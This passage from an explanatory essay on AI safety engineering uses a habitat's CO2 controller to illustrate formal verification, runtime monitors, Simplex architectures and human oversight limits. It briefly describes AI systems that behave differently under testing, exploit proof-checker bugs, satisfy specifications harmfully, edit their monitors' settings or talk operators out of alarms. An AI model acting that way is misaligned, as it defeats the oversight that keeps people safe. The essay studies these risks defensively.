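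Software that comes with such a proof is called *proof-carrying code*. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only this kind of code. They extend the idea to physical devices, so that a DNA synthesiser would check for a proof of safety before making a sequence, and a drone would check for one before taking off. They expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms, but people would mostly deploy ordinary code, because neural networks look too messy to verify.

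*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the argument using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the model. The certificate may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't justify enough confidence, partly because an AI might behave differently when it detects a test. They compare the situation to bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

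In the cabin, the world model is the one-line equation with its bound on sensor error, the specification is p ≤ 4, and anyone who reads the two-case proof can act as the verifier. The crew, however, want to know that they will be safe in the real cabin. That follows from the proof only if five premises are true:

1. The model covers everything that can happen in the plant.
2. The specification rules out everything that would harm people.
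3. The sensors and actuators behave as the model assumes.
4. The program that runs is the one in the proof.
5. The checker accepts only valid proofs.

Some critics doubt there will be any proof to check. Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the theory of computation that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently complex AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes that the popular reading of this result would also undermine the established field of formal verification. Such results rule out a single procedure that could judge every possible program. Engineers need to verify only the program they have built, and they can build it with verification in mind.

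### What the model leaves out

A proof carries over to the real plant if the model includes every way the plant can behave:

real behaviours ⊆ modelled behaviours

As with reachable sets, the model is allowed to include behaviours that never occur, so it doesn't have to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for models that over-approximate wherever possible.

The cabin's model fails this condition because it fixes the crew's output at 0.7 mmHg an hour, so the proof, though valid, applies only to a crew that never exercises. If all four people exercised for half an hour when the level was 2.975 mmHg, it would reach about 4.7 mmHg even with the scrubber running.

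A more conservative model lets the crew's output take any value up to 1.5 mmHg an hour, about twice the average. The level then rises by at most 0.375 mmHg in 15 minutes with the scrubber off, and it can't rise with the scrubber on. The new bound is

2.5 + 0.3 + 0.375 = 3.175 mmHg

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the model specify a range of things people might do, without predicting which they will do, and that the proof hold for all of them.

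The scrubber can remove 1.5 mmHg of carbon dioxide an hour, so if the crew produce more than that, no rule for switching it can keep them safe indefinitely. One person exercising raises the crew's output to about 1.8 mmHg an hour. In the worst case, the exercise starts just after a check that left the scrubber off at nearly 2.8 mmHg. The level reaches 3.25 by the next check and then rises by 0.3 an hour, reaching 3.925 two and a half hours after the exercise began. Engineers can therefore prove the cabin safe if they assume that only one person exercises at a time, for at most two and a half hours, and waits for the level to return to 2.975 before starting, but the crew must follow these limits for the proof to apply.

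Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that adequate models exist for most of the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, getting data about the starting conditions that is good enough to derive strong guarantees would be very difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser is a hard case because it needs a proof that a new molecule will not harm people. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that modelling biology for this kind of proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

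Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for doubt about the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a controller that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The cabin's controller makes 35,040 checks a year. If ε is one in a million, the crew can be at least 96.6% confident of a safe year. But the formula doesn't provide ε. Engineers might estimate it from the records of similar cabins, but no such records exist for a new kind of AI acting in the wider world.

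Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply, because people can more easily challenge an assumption that is written down. They argue less convincingly that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan, whereas a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan.

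*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel raising a more fundamental worry, that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. The worry hardly matters for life support, because a new theory of gravity will not change how quickly four people fill a cabin with carbon dioxide.

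### Harms outside the specification

Carbon monoxide from an overheated cable could poison the crew without making "p ≤ 4" false. To prove that carbon monoxide stays below a safe limit, engineers must add the limit to the specification and an equation for the gas to the model. The equation requires an upper bound on how much carbon monoxide a fire could produce. If they assume conservatively that everything flammable burns, the bound will probably exceed any tolerable limit, and the proof will fail. This failure is useful because it shows that the crew need a separate detector, breathing masks and fewer flammable materials.

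A controller can also meet the specification in a harmful way. If it can open a valve to space, it can vent the cabin, which removes the carbon dioxide with the rest of the air and keeps "p ≤ 4" true throughout. Engineers can rule this out by setting minimum levels for oxygen and total pressure, but only if they anticipate it. A more capable controller is more likely to find a loophole they missed.

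Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The cabin's limit is at level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property. A general-purpose chatbot needs a much more ambitious specification. "Never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise because the harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using simpler conditions as stand-ins. In a habitat, limits on gases, pressure and temperature can serve as these stand-ins, and they are based on decades of experience.

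### Sensors and machines that break the assumptions

Dickson's point about starting conditions applies again at every check, because the controller gets the cabin's level only from its sensor. The guarantee also depends on the scrubber's condition, which changes with use. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want people to be able to monitor the model's assumptions while the system runs.

The cabin's proof provides a check of this kind. With the crew's output back at 0.7, the scrubber should never run continuously for more than an hour. The level is at most 2.975 mmHg when the scrubber starts, so after an hour it is at most 2.175, the sensor reads at most 2.475, and the controller switches the scrubber off. If the scrubber is still running after an hour, an assumption is false. The absorbent may be spent, somebody may be exercising, or the sensor may be stuck at a high value. Even if the scrubber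 has removed nothing by then, the level is at most 2.975 + 0.7 = 3.675, so the crew have about 28 minutes before it reaches 4.

Similarly, once the cabin has settled into its normal range of 2.0 to 2.975 mmHg, the scrubber should never stay off for more than 75 minutes. By then the level is at least 2.875, so a working sensor reads above 2.5. If the sensor is stuck at a low value, the true level is at most 3.675, which again leaves 28 minutes.

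The crew could do both checks with a kitchen timer and a light wired to the fan. But a sleeping crew may cause false alarms, and the checks would miss a steady sensor offset because it doesn't change the timing. An alarm also means that the proof no longer applies, so something else has to keep the crew safe.

### The program that actually runs

The cabin's proof is about a control rule, but the real controller is a compiled program on a physical chip, which it probably shares with other programs. If one of those programs delays the next check, the level can rise from 2.8 mmHg to the limit in 103 minutes. The guarantee therefore still holds after a fairly long delay, but not after a crash that leaves the scrubber off overnight. A learned controller that continues to train in use is no longer the program in the proof after its first update.

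A regulator who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question and not some other one (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026).

Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware and operating system as well. Parts of this are clearly possible. Engineers have verified seL4, a small operating system core, and a US defence programme built verified flight software, including some for a helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. The main obstacle was the amount of labour required. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), the seL4 proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

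AI is now reducing that cost. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in several popular apps. According to the news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), people reviewed the specifications, and the agents wrote over six million lines of proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The work took four weeks and covered both the design and the code that runs on people's devices, because weaknesses often lie in the gap between them. When the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, the system proved that the altered versions were insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that the project did not cover the whole Signal app.

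A simple life-support controller has far less code than a messaging app, so the effort of proving its software correct may soon be a minor concern. The Signal proofs are less useful for premises about the physical system, because they cover how code behaves and do not have to account for worn absorbent or a fire.

### Trusting the proof checker

Tegmark and Omohundro say that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem, but it might still get an invalid proof past a faulty checker. If developers reward an AI whenever the checker accepts its proof, they also reward it for finding bugs in the checker. For this reason, Ammann's letter suggests that proof checkers would be valuable to verify.

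The usual protection is to keep the checker small. Checking a proof is mechanical, however long the proof took to find, so the checker can be short enough for people to inspect thoroughly. Separate teams can also write their own checkers and run them on the same proof. The vancomycin study lacked this protection for one step, where Rocq accepted the neural-network verifier's answer without checking it. In the cabin, the crew can check the whole proof with a pencil. This premise seems the easiest of the five to secure, because a checker works the same way whether the theorem is about a scrubber or a power grid.

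### Narrow plants and open environments

The argument works best for a plant like the cabin. The walls keep the air in, so conservation of mass gives a reliable equation. The level changes little between checks, and the controller can only switch a scrubber on or off. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have already built adequate models by hand for systems whose environment they know or control, such as aircraft controllers. They think building a model by hand may be impossible for an AI that deals directly with human users, the economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Such an AI would need a model learned from data, and learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

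Many real plants fall between these extremes. The engineers at a town's water works can model their pumps and chlorine doses well, but they can't list everything a storm might wash into the river. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a single system to combine strong models of its machinery with weaker models of its surroundings, though its overall guarantee would still depend on the weaker ones.

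Limiting the controller to a few actions can also make its intelligence irrelevant. With the fixed code in place, the agent can decide only whether to run the scrubber when the reading is below 2.5 mmHg, and the proof covers every choice it could make. The proof no longer does so if the agent can also direct a maintenance robot, change the fixed code over the network, or persuade a crew member to switch the scrubber off. The model would have to include those actions, and persuasion in particular is very hard to model. For a highly capable AI, much of the safety case therefore depends on showing that it has no other way to affect the habitat.

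### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put this argument into practice with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. As Ammann describes it, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications, including control of power grids.

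The programme has since changed a great deal:

| Part | Original plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for models, specifications and proofs, mainly for physical control systems | A broader toolkit that also covers software and hardware |
| Machine learning | £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| Applications | Physical and operational systems, such as energy networks | Eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million |

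In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said commercial AI was improving faster than he had expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would soon exist anyway. ARIA later dropped its planned second round of physical-control projects but allowed the existing ones to finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

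ARIA's programme has so far produced mostly theory, unfinished tools and early studies of possible applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 11 of the 22 theory projects as active in September 2026. The theory projects are together meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing models, specifications and proofs. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and began developing tools with companies. ARIA's accounts of the programme do not include a verified controller running a physical plant, so the programme has yet to test the argument on anything like a habitat.

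Controlling physical systems remains a longer-term aim. Ammann's thesis lists water treatment, medical devices and spacecraft among the possible applications. Meanwhile, the new projects could help protect a habitat's computers from intruders. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully. Metz, in *Cyber Defence* (2026), reports the same difficulty with ordinary software, where somebody must first write down how a program should behave, and no designer can anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. An AI could probably write the cabin's proof in seconds, but somebody would still have to measure how well the scrubber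 works and think to account for carbon monoxide.

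## Independent monitors and backup controllers

*Runtime assurance* can still protect the crew when an alarm shows that the cabin's safety proof no longer applies. A monitor watches an unproven controller and overrides it before the controlled system crosses a limit. This approach also suits controllers that are too complicated to prove safe, such as language-model agents, because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the equipment it uses to override the controller.

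In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived about 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) treat this as runtime assurance with the pilot as the unproven controller.

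### How control passes to the backup

The same steps repeat in every control cycle:

1. The unproven controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the plant's state from sensors and predicts where the command would lead.
3. A switching rule checks whether the backup controller could still keep everyone safe from there. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over. It is simpler than the main one, and engineers understand it better.
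5. A return rule determines when the main controller gets control back.

The switching rule has to look ahead because a plant can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed but cannot stop in time. Similarly, a carbon dioxide level of 3.9 mmHg is within the cabin's limit of 4 mmHg, but if the scrubber has failed and the backup takes half an hour to start, the level will exceed the limit.

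Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup's response each time. Calculating them in advance may be impossible for a complicated plant. Simulation is usually manageable, but its errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts.

The rule for returning control to the main controller also needs care. Some systems return it as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. Suppose the main controller has a stuck sensor and never starts its scrubber, and the monitor returns control whenever the carbon dioxide level falls to 2.5 mmHg. The level then climbs again, so the backup has to start seven or eight times a day. The air stays within the limit, but the backup wears out while the fault goes unnoticed. In a habitat, it seems better to keep the backup in charge until somebody has found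 the fault.

### The switching point for the cabin

Suppose the cabin has a backup scrubber as powerful as the main one, but it needs 30 minutes before it removes any carbon dioxide. In that time the level can rise by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 mmHg. The monitor's sensor may also read 0.3 too low. The monitor must therefore act when the reading reaches

4 − 0.3 − 0.35 = 3.35 mmHg

At that moment the true level is at most 3.65, and half an hour later it is at most 4.0.

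This assumes that the monitor checks continuously. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved with NASA's theorem-proving software that a monitor and backup keep a plant safe if three conditions are met. For the cabin they are:

- The cabin starts within the limit, at a level from which the backup could cope if the monitor called on it.
- As long as the main controller is in charge, the level stays within the limit, and whenever the monitor detects that the reading has reached the switching point, the backup can still cope.
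- From any such level, the backup keeps the cabin within the limit from then on.

The main controller can be a black box if engineers can bound its effect on the plant. In the cabin, the worst it can do is leave the scrubber off, which raises the level by 0.7 mmHg an hour.

Slagel and colleagues' own example is a braking vehicle, which keeps moving between the monitor's checks. They learned how often the monitor had to check by working through the proof. If the cabin's monitor checked only every 15 minutes, the level could rise by another 0.175 mmHg between checks, and the switching point would have to drop to 3.175 mmHg. With a check every five seconds, the correction is negligible.

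Exercise has a larger effect. One person exercising hard raises the crew's output to about 1.8 mmHg an hour, which increases the allowance for a half-hour start to 0.9 mmHg and lowers the switching point to 2.8 mmHg. The crew can avoid this low setting by agreeing to stop exercising as soon as the alarm sounds.

### From Simplex to Black-Box Simplex

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known form of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software while the plant kept running. A trusted controller would take over if the new one malfunctioned. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha argued that a complex program can do most of the work as long as a simple, well-tested one can always return the plant to a safe state. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls were based on those of the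 older 747.

The original Simplex design depends entirely on the backup controller and the switching rule, so engineers have to prove both correct. According to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021), a standard calculation produces both when the plant's equations and limits are linear. There is no direct method for nonlinear plants, which has limited the adoption of Simplex.

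Black-Box Simplex removes the need to prove the backup controller safe. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and an unproven planner extends it into a plan for reaching a lasting safe condition. The monitor simulates this plan. If it is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the stored plan, which it has already checked.

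In the cabin, a planner working in 15-minute steps might always propose leaving the scrubber off until the next check, then starting the backup and keeping it running. Suppose the reading is 3.1 mmHg. The true level is at most 3.4, and it can rise by 0.175 before the next check and a further 0.35 while the backup starts. The peak is therefore at most 3.925, so the monitor accepts the plan. At the next check the reading is 3.2, and the same plan could now peak at 4.025. The monitor rejects it and follows the rest of the stored plan, which starts the backup immediately.

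The safety proof relies on two facts: the stored plan is safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. A safe plan is therefore always available. A monitor that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, called transparency. Under this theorem, the main controller stays in charge throughout if it never puts the plant in a state from which it cannot safely recover, and if the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists and the monitor accepts it.

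In simulation, imperfect neural networks steered groups of F-16s. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the monitor, 15 aircraft crossed a circle at once and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. However, the plant model in the monitor must now be proven correct instead of the backup controller. If the model assumes that the backup scrubber works but its absorbent is actually spent, none of the stored plans can be relied on.

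### Filters that change the command

A switch replaces the controller completely, whereas a *filter* leaves it in charge and alters its commands as little as possible. The limits on an agent at the Korean air-handling plant were a crude filter because they could only pass or block its commands. A more refined filter calculates the safe command nearest to the one the controller issued.

Most such filters use a *control barrier function*, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. (The barrier certificates described earlier used the opposite sign.) With dx/dt = f(x, u), the filter allows a command u only if

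∇h(x) · f(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. Deep inside the safe set, the inequality lets the plant move quickly towards the edge. Near the edge it has to slow down, and at the edge it can't move outwards at all. Among the permitted commands, the filter selects the one closest to what the controller proposed:

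minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to the inequality above

Suppose the cabin's scrubber could run at any speed u from 0 to 1. With an exact sensor, the distance to the limit is h = 4 − p, and it changes at a rate of 1.5u − 0.7. If α(h) = h, with time in hours, the inequality becomes

u ≥ (0.7 − (4 − p)) / 1.5

| Level (mmHg) | Lowest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 3.30 or below | 0 |
| 3.65 | 0.23 |
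| 4.00 | 0.47 |

If the controller commands the scrubber off at 3.65 mmHg, the filter runs it at about a quarter speed instead. At 4 mmHg, the minimum speed the filter allows removes CO2 exactly as fast as the crew produce it, so the level cannot rise further. The filter adds 0.3 mmHg to the reading to allow for sensor error. Doubling α would delay the first intervention until 3.65 mmHg and make it more abrupt.

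Hobbs and colleagues compared switches and filters on a simulated vehicle approaching an obstacle, and both kept it safe. The filters intervened more smoothly but slightly earlier. A switch can flip back and forth near the boundary, which wears out equipment. A filter takes more computation, and it needs a safe set that the system can always stay inside using permitted commands. The main difficulty is finding a large set of this kind.

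In life support, the filter is also limited because it acts through the same scrubber as the main controller. It can correct a bad command but can't make up for a broken fan. A habitat could reasonably use both a filter for the controller's ordinary mistakes and a separate scrubber for hardware failures.

### A neural network on a microgrid

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested a Simplex design on a microgrid, a small local power network. A neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels, with a conventional controller as backup. The voltage had to stay within 3% of its target.

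The researchers found a barrier function that was positive wherever the backup controller could keep the voltage safe. At each 3.2-millisecond step, the monitor estimated the function's value one step ahead and subtracted an upper bound on the estimate's error. If the result was zero or less, or the grid was about to leave the range in which the error bound was valid, the backup took over. This takes far less computation than calculating reachable sets at every step.

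The researchers tested the monitor's timing with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched to the backup about three steps before the voltage would have crossed the limit, so most of the safe range remained usable. The neural network reached the target voltage faster than the backup did, and it never triggered the switch in ordinary runs.

The researchers then searched for slightly altered inputs that would make the network choose a dangerous command. Starting from 100,000 states, they found five to eight such inputs for each of three grid layouts. Every one led to a violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the monitor and backup active. The backup returned control to the network within a fraction of a second.

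The network also retrained itself on these failures while the backup controller was active. Retraining does not invalidate the safety argument, because the argument does not depend on how the network computes its commands.

The study ran entirely in a detailed simulator that the power industry uses. The attacks targeted the network, and the study did not test what happens when the monitor's own readings are false. A later version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, reports that safety also held under attack when the monitor had only an approximate model of the grid with a known error bound.

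### What independence means

Suppose the cabin's monitor shares a sensor with the main controller. The scrubber stops at 2.0 mmHg and the sensor sticks at that value. The controller doesn't restart the scrubber, and the monitor doesn't act because the reading never reaches 3.35 mmHg. The true level crosses the limit after (4 − 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.9 hours. With its own sensor, the monitor would activate the backup after 2 hours and 21 minutes at the latest, just in time.

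A check for flat readings would catch the stuck sensor, but not a steady offset. If the shared sensor read 1.2 mmHg too low, the monitor would not act until the true level reached 4.55 mmHg, after the crew had breathed air above the limit.

Two parts are independent with respect to some cause of failure if it cannot disable both. A monitor can be independent in one way and not in another, so engineers have to check each separately:

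| What to separate | What this requires | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The monitor has its own instruments, preferably of a different type | Both act on one false reading |
| Power | The monitor and backup have their own supply | One blown fuse stops both scrubbers and the alarm |
| Software | Separate programs on separate computers | One crash or bug disables both |
| Designers | Different people, and as far as possible different requirements documents | Both contain the same misunderstanding |
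| Write access | The controller cannot change the monitor's program, limits, readings or log | The controller raises the switching point |

A safety monitor can still be useful when it is only partly separated from the controller it checks. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural controller and its safety monitor on one computer, using software to keep them apart. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, a backup controller prevented failures caused by the neural network. The software separation protects the monitor from a crash in the network's operating system, but not from a failed power supply or processor.

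Write access to a monitor's settings matters more as controllers become more capable. A thermostat can't edit its alarm settings, but an agent with access to the habitat's network might, either by mistake or to get on with its task. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the monitor's settings in hardware that accepts changes only from a physical switch on the box.

The monitor also should not need the controller's cooperation. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft specification by Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), applies this principle to AI agents. Each agent sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and a server marks the agent as unreachable when the signals stop, since a crashed agent can't report its own crash. A human operator or a safety program can overrule the agent's report about itself. A heartbeat shows only that a program is running, so the cabin would still need a sensor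 to check the air.

### Programs that fail together

Of the items in the table, designers are probably the hardest to separate. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor.

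Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each program. Individually, the programs were very reliable: six never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. In two of those tests, eight programs failed. Different people had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, and sometimes quite different mistakes caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

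Algirdas Avižienis and others who favoured running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote criticised the experiment. They argued that the students had not followed the method's strict development rules, and that better specifications and more testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, and had never claimed that voting was useless.

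Their own data support this reply. A majority vote among three of the programs failed on average about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed several hundred times less often. Having different people write the programs is therefore worthwhile, but engineers can't calculate the chance that two programs fail together by multiplying their failure probabilities, just as they can't for sensors with a common cause of failure.

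A monitor has some advantage over a second copy of the controller because its task is different and much simpler. It only has to compare a reading with a limit, such as 3.35, whereas the controller may be planning the whole day's energy use. The monitor and controller can still share a mistake. If the requirements mistakenly give a limit as 5 mmHg, two teams working separately will build that error into both. Testing is needed to determine how reliable the two are together.

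### When stopping is not safe

Many machines have an easy backup, which is to stop. An autonomous car can pull over, and a drone can land. Mehmood and colleagues point out that fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but a group of them can fly in separate circles until a person intervenes.

A monitor can't make a habitat safe by switching everything off. If it did so at a reading of 3.35 mmHg, the carbon dioxide level could pass the limit half an hour later. The safe condition has to include a working backup scrubber, power to run it and enough absorbent to last until somebody repairs the main one. Lithium hydroxide, a common absorbent in spacecraft, takes up less than its own weight of carbon dioxide. Four people need at least 4.4 kg of it a day, so a two-week backup requires more than 60 kg.

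Insulin pumps also cannot always fall back safely by stopping. Pausing insulin protects a patient whose blood glucose is falling, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after some hours without it. The MiniMed 670G therefore returns to a preset background dose when it leaves automatic mode.

The backup also needs regular tests, since a scrubber that has stood unused for a year may not start. The crew can run it for an hour each month and measure the fall in carbon dioxide. They should also time how long it takes to start. If startup has slowed from 30 minutes to 45, the switching point has to fall from 3.35 to 3.175.

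### The cost of false alarms

People may stop using a monitor that acts too early, even if acting early is safer in theory. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's requirements had an unexpected order of priority, with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. To set the timing, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The engineers concluded that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

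The cabin's monitor could also cause false alarms. Under the original rule, the controller starts the scrubber at a reading of 3 mmHg, so the true level can reach 3.3 in normal use. If the monitor's sensor reads 0.3 too high, it shows 3.6 and the monitor switches to the backup although nothing is wrong. Lowering the switching point to 2.8 to allow for exercise would make false alarms much more frequent, because the level passes 2.8 in nearly every cycle, about nine times a day.

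A more accurate sensor for the monitor would eliminate the false alarms and preserve the guarantee. With an error of at most 0.1 mmHg, the switching point rises to 3.55 and the highest reading in normal use falls to 3.4. The rule with a threshold of 2.5 also avoids false alarms, because it keeps the true level at or below 2.975, so even the less accurate sensor never reads above 3.275.

The monitor also needs a rule for what to do when its sensor is unreliable. Auto GCAS stays inactive if equipment it relies on has failed, because a needless manoeuvre near the ground could be fatal. In the cabin, starting the backup unnecessarily does little harm, so a sensor that fails or gives implausible readings should trigger it.

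### What human supervisors miss

Some designs use a person as the monitor. People can notice things no designer thought of, such as a burning smell, but they are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges were accurate and contradicted it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. The students were not professionals, but their gauges were also simpler than those in a control room.

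A language-model agent may strengthen the effect because it can explain why a doubtful reading is nothing to worry about. The crew would do better to read the handheld meter before the agent's message.

Supervisors also lose practice. Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the routine work through which operators keep their skills, yet they must still take over in the hardest situations. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots' handling of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the usual map display. These mental skills seem closer to what a habitat's crew would need.

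More recently, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of the drop in detection.

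When the monitor's alarm sounds, the crew may be asleep and may have only half an hour before carbon dioxide in the cabin reaches 4 mmHg. The backup should therefore start automatically, which gives the crew time to find the fault. They can stay in practice by running the scrubber by hand every few weeks and by finding faults that a colleague has introduced on purpose.

### IEC 61511 and the 2025 guidance

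Chemical plants and refineries have long had rules for separate safety systems. The international standard IEC 61511 distinguishes the ordinary control system from the *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that acts when the plant approaches a dangerous condition. Owners must analyse the hazards and specify how much each safety function has to reduce the risk. They must also test these functions periodically, control any bypasses and assess the risk of cyber-attack.

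The standard requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that its failures can't compromise the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the standard. The two should not share a device whose failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The cabin's stuck sensor is this kind of device. The standard also normally requires a way to trigger the protection by hand without going through the safety system's logic.

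IEC 61511 covers only process plants, but its reasoning also applies well to spacecraft. It even accounts for plants that are safe only while something is controlling them.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, which is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. One reason given is that such models can invent plausible but false information. CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, published the guidance with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries.

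For monitoring, the agencies recommend that operators:

- list every AI component and everything that depends on it
- log its inputs and outputs under an identity of its own
- define safe operating bounds and watch for drift
- know how often the system gives false alarms and misses real problems
- involve people in critical decisions, with particular caution where AI directly influences control, because trouble can escalate before anyone notices

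CISA says AI systems should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. It advises operators to document how to bypass or replace the AI and to add its new ways of failing to their existing safety and emergency procedures. It also warns that staff may lose manual skills and that faulty alarms can distract them, and it recommends training staff to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses. Checking a carbon dioxide reading requires a separate meter, because people can't reliably sense the gas.

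The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical targets. It suggests using other sensors as one possible trigger for human review, but unlike IEC 61511, it doesn't specify when a shared sensor is unacceptable. An operator could follow most of it, with logs, bounds and a person in the loop, and still have a monitor that reads the same stuck sensor as the controller.

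## What testing and operating hours can show

A monitor and a controller that share a sensor may run for years without trouble because the sensor never happens to stick. Operators still tend to treat a long record without failures as good evidence of safety. They can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from such a record, but the limit is usually much higher than people expect.

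### The 3/n bound

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. Its probability of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

For equipment that acts only on demand, such as the cabin's backup, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the probability of failure per demand after n demands without a failure.

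If the cabin's controller has kept the air safe for a year, we can say with 95% confidence only that its average failure rate is below about three a year, which is too high a limit to show that it is safe. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in ten million hours would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one unit. If one failure occurred during the test, the required time would rise to about 47 million hours.

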